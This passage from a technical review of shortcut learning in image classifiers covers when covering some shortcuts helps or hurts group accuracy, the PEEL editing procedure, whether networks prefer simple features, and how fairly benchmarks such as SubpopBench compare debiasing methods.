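| Both mislead | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 2.20 |

Without edits, the classifier is right on the group where only shortcut one misleads, because the core feature and shortcut two together outweigh it (2.20 + 1.73 − 2.94 = 0.99). Covering shortcut two lowers the margin to 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier gets the group wrong. This happens whenever the covered shortcut favored the correct class by at least as much as the group's original margin.

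The lowest margin in each column never falls as the designers cover more shortcuts. It rises from −2.48 to −0.75 if they cover shortcut two, and to 0.46 if they cover shortcut one. This fits the results on UrbanCars, where group DRO with labels for one shortcut narrowed the gap for pictures in which both shortcuts mislead but widened one of the other gaps, which worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown.

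Designers can leave some shortcuts uncovered, because the model classifies every group correctly if the core vote exceeds the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' votes. In the example, the core vote is 2.20. Covering shortcut one is enough because the remaining shortcut's vote is 1.73, but covering only shortcut two leaves a vote of 2.94. Starting with the shortcut that has the largest vote minimizes the number that designers have to cover.

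These methods have to edit every training image. If they set shortcut one at random in only half of the images, it would still predict the label correctly 72.5% of the time and its vote would be 0.97. When both shortcuts mislead, the margin would then be 2.20 − 0.97 − 1.73 = −0.51, so the model would still misclassify that group.

#### Tests on images

Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Across all combinations of shortcuts that the edits covered, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy had the predicted sign. When an edit removed a helpful shortcut but left a misleading one in place, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

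Contrary to one prediction, groups in which the only misleading shortcuts were already covered lost 8.5 points when another shortcut was covered. The core feature here was weak, and the shortcuts had been correcting some of its errors.

The effect also appeared in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy:

| Covered | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
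|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Covering some shortcuts does not stop a network from relying on others. When the cat and dog pictures had eight shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four could mislead the network.

### Edits that change the label

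An image generator used to replace the lake in a picture of a bird may also alter the bird, and the program that checks the edit may not detect the change. Alavi uses the term "false accept" for an edit that changes the core feature but enters the training data with the old label. False accepts make the core feature look less reliable than it is.

If the core feature is right with probability *p* and a share δ of the accepted edits are false, then the core feature matches the training label with probability *p*(1 − δ) + (1 − *p*)δ. All groups stay right as long as δ is below

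δ* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1),

where *R* is the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' votes and σ(*R*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*R*)) turns it back into a probability.

In the example with shortcut one covered, *R* is 1.73 and σ(*R*) is 0.85, so the limit is (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.80 = 6.25%. At that rate, the core feature appears to be right 85% of the time, as often as shortcut two. With both shortcuts covered, *R* is 0, σ(*R*) is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%, so mistakes in checking are less dangerous when more shortcuts are covered.

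A single bad edit can make a classifier rely on the remaining shortcut if that shortcut is right in every training image and the classifier fits them all perfectly. Suppose the background is covered, the watermark always matches the label, and one edit turns a waterbird into a landbird while keeping the waterbird label and watermark. To fit this picture, the classifier has to label a landbird with a waterbird's watermark as a waterbird. Genuine pictures with a misleading watermark look the same, so the classifier will get them wrong after training. Alavi proves that the linear classifier with the widest margin can then ignore the core feature altogether. In a simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularization protects against this, as does a single genuine picture with a misleading watermark.

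Deep networks were also sensitive to false accepts, though the effect was less abrupt on the cat and dog pictures. On Waterbirds with the watermark, 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Alavi's predicted limits of 10% for this case and 50% for full coverage were too optimistic. Allowing for the rarity of waterbirds gives limits of 3% and 21%, which fit better, but Alavi derived this correction after seeing the results.

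### PEEL

Alavi builds a procedure on this theory and calls it PEEL, for propose, edit, evaluate and learn:

1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, apply them, and let an automatic validator filter the results.
2. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the network's score, compared with edits known to be irrelevant.
3. Inspect a small random sample of the accepted edits of each influential kind, and drop any kind that changes the label too often.
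4. Retrain the network on edited images, with a penalty if its answers for the original and the edited image differ.
5. Repeat until no remaining edit changes the score more than an irrelevant one does.

The second step measures changes in the score, because a test that looks only for changes in the answer can miss a shortcut. When several shortcuts agree, altering one rarely changes the answer, since the others still support it. On the pictures with eight shortcuts, a test based on changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while PEEL's test found all eight.

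The third step, inspection, matters as much. On Waterbirds with the watermark, Alavi included a harmful edit that pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the original label. PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy with the inspection, which caught this edit, and 85.6% without the inspection.

#### Exact and generated edits

A second version, MD-PEEL, bases its proposals on the network's mistakes. A vision-language model describes the pictures the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it classifies correctly with the most confidence. A language model uses the differences between these descriptions to guess what the shortcut might be. MD-PEEL then either picks a matching edit from a library of exact edits or uses an image generator to make one. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a dataset in which the location is the shortcut, and its harder version links several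 classes with several locations.

| Dataset | Standard training | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
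| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, MD-PEEL beat both methods that use group labels on all three datasets where such edits exist. But exact edits exist for these datasets only because researchers built the images from separate parts, and the library includes the operations that separate those parts again. The network's mistakes were enough to identify the right edit in the library, which is easier than inventing one.

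Generated edits are closer to what a practitioner would have. They beat standard training on five of the six benchmarks and gave the best result on the harder version of Spawrious. Where exact edits were available, the generated ones scored 13 to 22 points lower.

Alavi blames the image editor for this shortfall. The editor rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background to the other kind. On CelebA, MD-PEEL correctly identified gender as the shortcut but could not edit it reliably. In one of three runs, the inspection rejected the edit that changed gender directly and left one about beards and one that was irrelevant. In the other two runs, it rejected every edit, so the procedure returned the network from standard training.

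## Are shortcuts simpler than the features we want?

Designers who cannot edit a shortcut out of their images often use methods that assume the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature. These methods assume both that networks prefer simple features and that the feature they prefer is the wrong one. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim, and both claims depend on what "simple" means.

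### Four meanings of "simple"

| A feature is simple if it is | Measurement | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| Learned early | Training steps until the network's answers follow it | Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, SPARE |
| Solvable by a small model | Fewest parameters that fit the labels | Small language models used as bias models |
| Separable with few linear pieces | Straight pieces in the decision boundary | The datasets of Shah and colleagues |
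| Low in noise | Size of the feature relative to its random variation | The theory behind SPARE |

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists further definitions, including one based on a feature's size and position in the image. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes shortcuts as features that are easy to learn but misleading. This makes the assumption true by definition, because a misleading feature that networks learn late would not count as a shortcut.

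Measures of simplicity can disagree about the same feature. One example is the parity of ten numbers, each +1 or −1, which is their product. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows that 11 hidden units are enough to compute it exactly, so a small model can solve it. But the time gradient descent needs to learn parity grows exponentially with the length of the list. Knowing nine of the ten numbers doesn't help predict the product, because the remaining number can still flip its sign.

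Counting linear pieces and measuring noise can also lead to different conclusions about which feature is simpler. In Shah and colleagues' dataset, the number that needed only one threshold predicted the label less reliably than the others did.

### Which cue a network picks

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of single objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, with three possible values for each. In training, these four cues varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly. In the test images they varied independently, which revealed the cue the network had used.

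All three architectures preferred colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer scored near 100% when the test labels followed colour and 33.3%, the rate for guessing, when they followed any other cue. A ResNet relied less on colour and also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little over ten random initializations. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks preferred size.

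Scimeca and colleagues then looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training images. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks' preferences followed the same order. They attribute this to simple solutions filling more of the parameter space, which makes training more likely to end at one. Networks that started close to an orientation-based solution kept it, but those that started further away increasingly ended up using colour.

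Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, found a similar order when the simple cue alone did not determine the label. Du paired photographs with handwritten digits so that, for example, a 1 appeared only beside cars and cats. After training, Du combined digits and photographs freely. The network classified 99.7% of the images with a 1 as a car or a cat, and 99% of the dogs beside a 1 as cats. It used the digit to narrow down the classes and the photograph to choose between those that remained.

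These experiments are good evidence that networks prefer cues a small model can use. They don't show that such cues are shortcuts, because colour would be the core feature in a task about colour.

### Predictivity and availability

Real cues are rarely equally good predictors. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily the network can pick it up. They generated each example from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, whose signs matched the label with chosen probabilities. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor and placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Changing the amplification factor changes a feature's availability without affecting its predictivity.

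Some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal, since two imperfect cues may predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, networks could rely more on a shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was a worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

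The theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and relies on several approximations. In it, *a* is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance between its class average and zero, in standard deviations. The network is biased towards the more amplified feature if that feature also has the larger product *a*μ. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.282, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.036. The network is therefore biased towards the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. The rule predicts the direction of the bias but not its size.

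In images, an object's size had an effect similar to amplification. A ResNet-18 relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was the better predictor. On a version of Waterbirds where the bird correctly predicted the label 99% of the time, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each reduced this drop in accuracy.

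The background in Waterbirds fits the assumption, but partly because it fills much of the picture. In a collection of close-ups, a network might learn the bird before the background. Even in Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tested two shortcut labels and found that the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

### Learning both features at the same time

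Methods such as Just Train Twice rely on a point in training when the network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature, and a simple shortcut doesn't guarantee one. Qiu and colleagues tested whether such a point exists, using artificial data where they could set the complexity of both features.

Each example is a list of +1s and −1s in three parts. The core feature is a function of the first part and always equals the label. The shortcut is a function of the second part and agrees with the label with probability λ. The third part is irrelevant. Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function:

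- Parity is the product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>…*x<sub>d</sub>*.
- A staircase function is the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>…*x<sub>d</sub>*.

A network can learn a staircase step by step. With three numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, and the longer products correct the remaining mistakes. A network can't make this kind of partial progress on parity, and Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more like real data than parity is.

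In the parity experiment, the shortcut used 4 numbers, the core feature used 10, and λ was 0.9. The network first followed the shortcut completely and learned the core feature later, which is the order that early-learning methods require. With staircases of 7 and 14 numbers, it learned both features at the same time, even though the shortcut was still simpler.

The shortcut also slowed the learning of the core feature. Suppose that the network has learned only the shortcut and gives the shortcut's answer a probability of λ. The error signal is then 1 − λ on the aligned examples, whose share is λ, and λ on the conflicting ones, whose share is 1 − λ. This adds up to 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 if there were no correlation. The gradient that teaches the core feature is therefore multiplied by

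4λ(1 − λ),

which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99.

The network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99, when it had an endless supply of new examples, but with limited data the delay lowered its final accuracy. Shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature also caused delays, so a shortcut can do harm without being much simpler than the core feature. The reversed Waterbirds task also suggested this.

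#### Where the early-learning methods fail

Qiu and colleagues then checked whether Just Train Twice and SPARE could find the bias-conflicting examples. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of bias-conflicting examples a method selects by the number of examples that are selected, bias-conflicting, or both, so 1 is perfect. One test used staircases of 10 and 14 numbers with 60,000 examples. The other used pairs of photographs, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as a shortcut that gave the right label 95% of the time.

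On both datasets, the best score at any stopping point was below 0.5. Training with extra weight on the best set found did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs.

A method can work despite a low Jaccard score. Just Train Twice's error set on Waterbirds would score only about 0.3, but the method still worked, partly because the wrongly selected images helped correct the class imbalance. The two hard datasets have balanced classes, so wrongly selected images don't help in this way.

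Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to the complexity of the shortcut, and most image benchmarks use such networks.

### Separate neurons and last-layer retraining

In the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained, different neurons learned the two features. Some hidden neurons developed large weights on the shortcut's inputs early in training. Other neurons, which had not responded to the shortcut at the start, learned the core feature later. When λ was high, the shortcut neurons kept their large weights even after the network had learned the core feature.

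Last-layer retraining works on these networks mainly by disconnecting the shortcut neurons, as the average weights in the final layer show:

| Task and stage | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Parity, after retraining on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase, before retraining | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Staircase, after retraining on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

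This does not depend on which feature the network learned first. On the two hard datasets, retraining the last layer raised the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature from 0.56 to 0.62 on one and from 0.38 to 0.55 on the other. The debiasing algorithms in the same comparison reached at most 0.28.

The evidence for separate neurons is weaker in photographs. On Waterbirds, a new final layer trained to classify birds relied on 135 neurons, and one trained to classify backgrounds relied on 72. The two sets shared 6 neurons, close to the roughly 5 expected if sets of these sizes were drawn at random from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The overlap is small enough for last-layer retraining to work, but it doesn't show that training separates the features.

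In Du's experiment, where the digit ruled out some classes in every training image, retraining recovered only part of the core feature. It raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%.

### Why a perfect core feature can lose

An early preference for simple features does not explain why networks fail to switch later to a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to a preference for wide margins, where an example's margin is its label (+1 or −1) times the model's score. In their example, the input is

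(10 × shortcut, core feature, 298 noise values).

The core feature equals the label in every training example, and the shortcut does so in about 90%. A classifier needs only one threshold to use either feature, so using the shortcut does not take a smaller model or fewer linear pieces than using the core feature. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

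With long training, the classifier approaches the one with the widest margin, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so using it requires a weight of only 0.1, but this gives the exceptions a margin of −1. The classifier can correct these errors by memorizing the noise in those examples.

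Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise values. Raising the margin of each exception by 2 requires noise weights whose squares add up to about 0.04. The shortcut adds 0.01, for a total of 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. The noise weights also change the margins of other examples, and correcting for this raises the total, but it stays below 1.

Puli and colleagues prove that the classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut has few enough exceptions and a large enough scale, and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples. The linear models of Hermann and colleagues showed little bias, probably because their data contained no separate noise inputs to memorize.

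A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that discourage margins from growing past a certain point, and show that spectral decoupling is one of them. Without group labels for training or validation, spectral decoupling reached worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on Waterbirds and 70.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.5% for standard training and 71.7% and 53.3% for Just Train Twice.

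These losses assume that the core feature determines the label, whichever feature is simpler. That is reasonable for birds and hair colour but false for the red-and-green Colored MNIST, because some of its labels are flipped.

### Changing what the network prefers

A network's design and training procedure also affect which feature it relies on. Li and colleagues found that, on coloured digits, smaller training batches reduced reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it.

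*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* changes the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The researchers instead used a curve through about 50 adjustable points and learned its shape in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a new network with the curve fixed, and the outer loop adjusts the curve to improve that network's accuracy on validation data.

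The researchers tested this on images that paired a digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label. With ReLU, the network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. They then learned one activation function using validation data in which only the digit mattered, and another using data in which only the photograph did. Networks trained on the same images relied on different halves depending on which of the two activation functions they used.

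The steering only partly worked. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs without the shortcut, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. Still, the experiment shows that which features are easy to learn depends partly on the architecture. The validation data was needed to identify which half was right.

### The case for keeping the preference

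Large networks can memorize random labels, and a common explanation for why they still generalize is that they are biased toward simple functions. Suppressing that bias could therefore do more harm than good. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the activation functions learned for ordinary image classification, starting from ReLU, resembled those already in wide use and hardly improved accuracy. But more complex functions helped on regression, arithmetic tasks and many tabular datasets.

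*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares how different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, affect what a network learns. In its analysis, ordinary gradient descent learns features one by one, strongest first, while the newer optimizer Muon learns strong and weak features together. One task used a single rule across seven input formats and seven output formats, and the training data covered 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found the rule and handled the other 35, but a simplified version of Muon memorized the 14 training combinations.

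In one experiment, each handwritten training digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed its label. On digits without the pixel, gradient descent did better than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, and worse if it had been bright. A very small model could use the faint pixel, yet gradient descent learned the digit first. In that case, a method that suppressed whatever the network learned first would have suppressed the digit, which was the core feature.

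Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preference can also protect against shortcuts. They model training as a search for the solution with the lowest value of

bits to describe the model + *N* × extra bits per label,

where *N* is the number of training examples. The extra bits measure how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. These invented figures show how the choice changes with the amount of data:

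| Solution | Bits for the model | Extra bits per label | Cheapest when *N* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.30 | below 4,500 |
| Bird | 1,000 | 0.10 | 4,500 to 90,000 |
| Bird, background and clues to the place | 10,000 | 0 | above 90,000 |

The last solution uses details of each photograph to work out where it was taken, and therefore how far to trust the background. It is a shortcut because it fails in new places, but it is more complex than the core feature. A preference for simple solutions keeps the network from using it until there is enough data. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with a colour and a watermark drawn from a bank of patterns, and the networks switched between features in the predicted order.

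Methods that suppress simplicity carry different risks. Just Train Twice reweights the training examples, and the second network can still find a simple rule for the reweighted data. Such methods are at risk mainly when the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, as it was when environment inference failed in the paired colour and shape experiment. Methods that change the preference for simplicity itself, through the optimizer or the architecture, also risk losing the general rules that this preference helps networks find.

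### Checking the assumption on a new dataset

Designers can test the assumption for a suspected shortcut if they have a few hundred images labelled for both features, with all groups equally large. With 500 images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 2.2 percentage points. The measures that Qiu and colleagues used suggest this procedure:

1. Train the network in the standard way and save a copy after every epoch, or more often at the start.
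2. For each copy, measure how often its answers match the core feature and how often they match the shortcut.
3. Refit the final layer of each copy to predict each feature in turn, which shows what the network has learned but does not yet use.
4. Apply the chosen method's rule for finding exceptions to each copy, and compare the result with the true exceptions among training images labelled for this purpose.

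In a balanced two-class task, a network that uses only the shortcut matches it 100% of the time and matches the core feature 50% of the time. If the copies come close to this pattern at some point, the assumption holds for this shortcut, and that is the time to look for exceptions. If both curves rise together, as they did with the staircases, no stopping point will separate the groups well. If the core feature's curve rises first, suppressing what the network learns first would remove the wrong feature.

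The test should use the same pretraining, architecture, optimizer and batch size as the final model, since each of these can change the result. Training separate networks on the two features would show which is easier to learn in isolation, but it wouldn't account for how well each feature predicts the label, which can reverse the order. The test also covers only shortcuts that someone has thought to label.

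## What benchmark comparisons show, with and without group labels

Designers who cannot try every method on their own data must rely on published comparisons. Many papers copy their competitors' scores from earlier publications that tuned methods and used group labels differently. A fair comparison tunes all methods alike and counts every group label they use, including those used only to choose a model.

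### The same tuning for every method

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each dataset, they tried every algorithm with 16 random combinations of settings, then reran its best combination three times from different random starting points.

The hardest version of the benchmark has no group labels for training or validation. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group, so group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst class. Yang and colleagues chose the settings by worst-class accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any class. The table gives worst-group accuracy for seven of the algorithms. "Classifier retraining" keeps the features from standard training and refits the classifier on class-balanced training data, while last-layer retraining refits it on validation data.

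| Method | Average of 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 52.9% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 13.7% | 62.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 64.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO over classes | 64.5% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 67.4% |
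| Classifier retraining | 66.1% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 67.1% |

Of the methods that treat whatever a network learns first as the shortcut, the two oldest did poorly. Learning from Failure beat standard training on only two of the 12 datasets. Just Train Twice beat standard training by 0.2 points on average, but would be 1.5 points behind without the CheXpert dataset.

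### Where the gains come from

Last-layer retraining beat standard training by an average of 6.3 points across the 12 datasets, but the gain came from four of them: CheXpert (34.1 points), Waterbirds (19.9), CelebA (16.1) and CXRMultisite (10.7), another set of chest X-rays. On the other eight, it was 0.6 points worse on average.

The largest of these gains, on CheXpert, has little to do with shortcuts. The attributes that define the groups are almost unrelated to the label, but one class is about nine times as common as the other. Sampling the two classes equally often alone raises worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%.

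Yang and colleagues separate the two problems by splitting a classifier's prediction into three factors. For a label *y*, core features *c* and an attribute *a* such as the background,

P(*y* | *c*, *a*) = [P(*c* | *y*) / P(*c*)] × [P(*a* | *y*, *c*) / P(*a* | *c*)] × P(*y*).

A shortcut distorts the middle factor, and a rare class distorts the last one. In some datasets an attribute value is rare, and in others the test images have attribute values that never occur in training.

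The feature layers and the classifier were trained separately, with or without balanced data for each, to see which part of the network needs correcting. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training.

| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced data for the classifier | Balanced data for the features |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare class | +11.9 | −0.2 |
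| Rare attribute | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For shortcuts, this supports Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that standard training learns good enough features and only the final layer needs correcting. The claim does not extend to rare or unseen attributes. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

### What the validation set gives away

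Without group labels, designers still need a rule for deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared such rules with choosing the stopping point that had the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. On six representative datasets, choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, while choosing by worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8. Over all 12 datasets, the drops were 10.2 and 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels on validation data may be unnecessary if the selection rule is good.

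This conclusion is too optimistic for strong shortcuts, because some validation sets contain group information even when the group labels aren't used. The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so a classifier that uses only the background gets 50% of each class right, and its low worst-class accuracy reveals the problem. If the validation data were as skewed as the training set, the same classifier would get 95% of each class right and appear excellent.

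CXRMultisite is closer to the data a hospital would have. 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from another, and the validation images are a random sample with the same skew. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points there, only slightly fewer than the 8.2 points lost when choosing by overall accuracy.

The balanced validation set also explains why last-layer retraining does so well on Waterbirds without group labels. The method fits the final layer to validation images, so balancing the two classes also balances all four groups. Without Waterbirds, classifier retraining, which fits the final layer using only training images, has a higher average than last-layer retraining (65.1% against 64.2%).

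Wang and colleagues kept the features of their ProME network fixed and fitted a new final layer to group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. The validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, and the network has not memorized them.

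Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but its published results used them for tuning. In SubpopBench, where it had no validation group labels, it scored 15.5 points below its published result on Waterbirds and 32.8 points below on CelebA. The implementations differ, so these gaps only roughly estimate how much the labels help.

### When benchmarks disagree

An average over 12 datasets is useful only if the datasets measure the same thing. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the rankings of methods often differed between SubpopBench datasets. For example, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts.

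They propose three tests for a benchmark:

- **Failure of standard training:** a network trained in the standard way should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The last test needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one network in the standard way and another with weights inversely proportional to group size, and compute

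*K* = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | standard network) ].

If the reweighted network gives the correct labels three times the probability, *K* is log 3, or 1.1. A high value should mean that the shortcut is what makes the task hard. To check this, Bell and colleagues added noise to the images in Waterbirds. Noise on the backgrounds made the shortcut less useful and lowered *K*, while noise on the birds raised it.

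| Benchmark | *K* | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | Passes all three |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | Passes all three |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | Passes all three |
| ImageNetBG (objects on swapped backgrounds) | −0.01 | Fails all three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | Fails convergent validity |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | No figure for convergent validity |

*K* can be high even without a shortcut, because weights based on group size also correct for a rare class. This matters for CheXpert, which has nearly the same *K* as Waterbirds, although Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between attribute and label in CheXpert and a very strong one in Waterbirds.

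The ranking on NICO++ is also unreliable. Its test set has about 350 groups with 50 images each, and an accuracy of 35% measured on 50 images has a standard error of almost seven percentage points. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, last-layer retraining scored highest on both NICO++ and Waterbirds. Some of the disagreement between the two benchmarks may therefore be noise.

Four methods had high worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks: classifier retraining, reweighting, balanced sampling and group DRO. They are among the simplest methods in the comparison, and the first three do little more than balance the data.

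Bell and colleagues suggest that designers compute *K* for their own dataset and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. In a test on eight datasets, the method chosen this way was best or tied for best on five. But it did badly on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and the average gain over always using group DRO was only 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for always using balanced sampling. Computing *K* also requires group labels, so this approach does not help designers who have none.

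### Eight training images per group

In most benchmarks, even the rare groups have dozens or hundreds of images. Delzer and Bender tested far smaller groups. They cut four datasets down to 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and made the shortcut match the label 98% of the time. This left eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They built two versions of each dataset, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group, and added the follicle dataset in its original form.

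All methods started from the same networks, which had no pretraining. All except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) received the true group labels. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the features, while RR-ClArC only penalizes its use. The table averages the results over the nine settings.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
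| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best average over groups in six of the nine settings, but Bender helped to devise it, and its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data. It did not help in one of the two tumour tasks, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason because they could not judge by eye whether the edited tissue images were realistic.

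Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, fitted the new final layer to 32 images that the network had already trained on. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to correct. On the follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still misclassified some, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods (70.8%).

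#### Why tuning fails

If a rare group has two validation images, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on 40% of such images has a 0.16 probability of getting both right. If designers try 20 settings with this same 40% accuracy, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 1 − 0.84<sup>20</sup>, or 97%.

In the experiments, the validation data sometimes favoured worse settings. P-ClArC's users must choose the layer at which to remove the shortcut. In one of the hair-colour tasks, validation accuracy was highest for layer 1, while test accuracy was highest for layer 6. On the follicle data, a different way of computing the shortcut's direction would have raised average group accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the validation data favoured the worse one. This problem is greatest for methods with many settings,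 since each extra setting is another chance to pick a network that did well on the validation data by luck. Delzer and Bender think group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had so little to tune.

The comparison also tested group labels obtained automatically, by clustering heat maps of the pixels that the network used. The clustering worked well for coloured squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background, but it produced no usable labels in four of the nine settings. For faces, the clusters often matched background colour instead of gender.

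### Comparison tables from 2026

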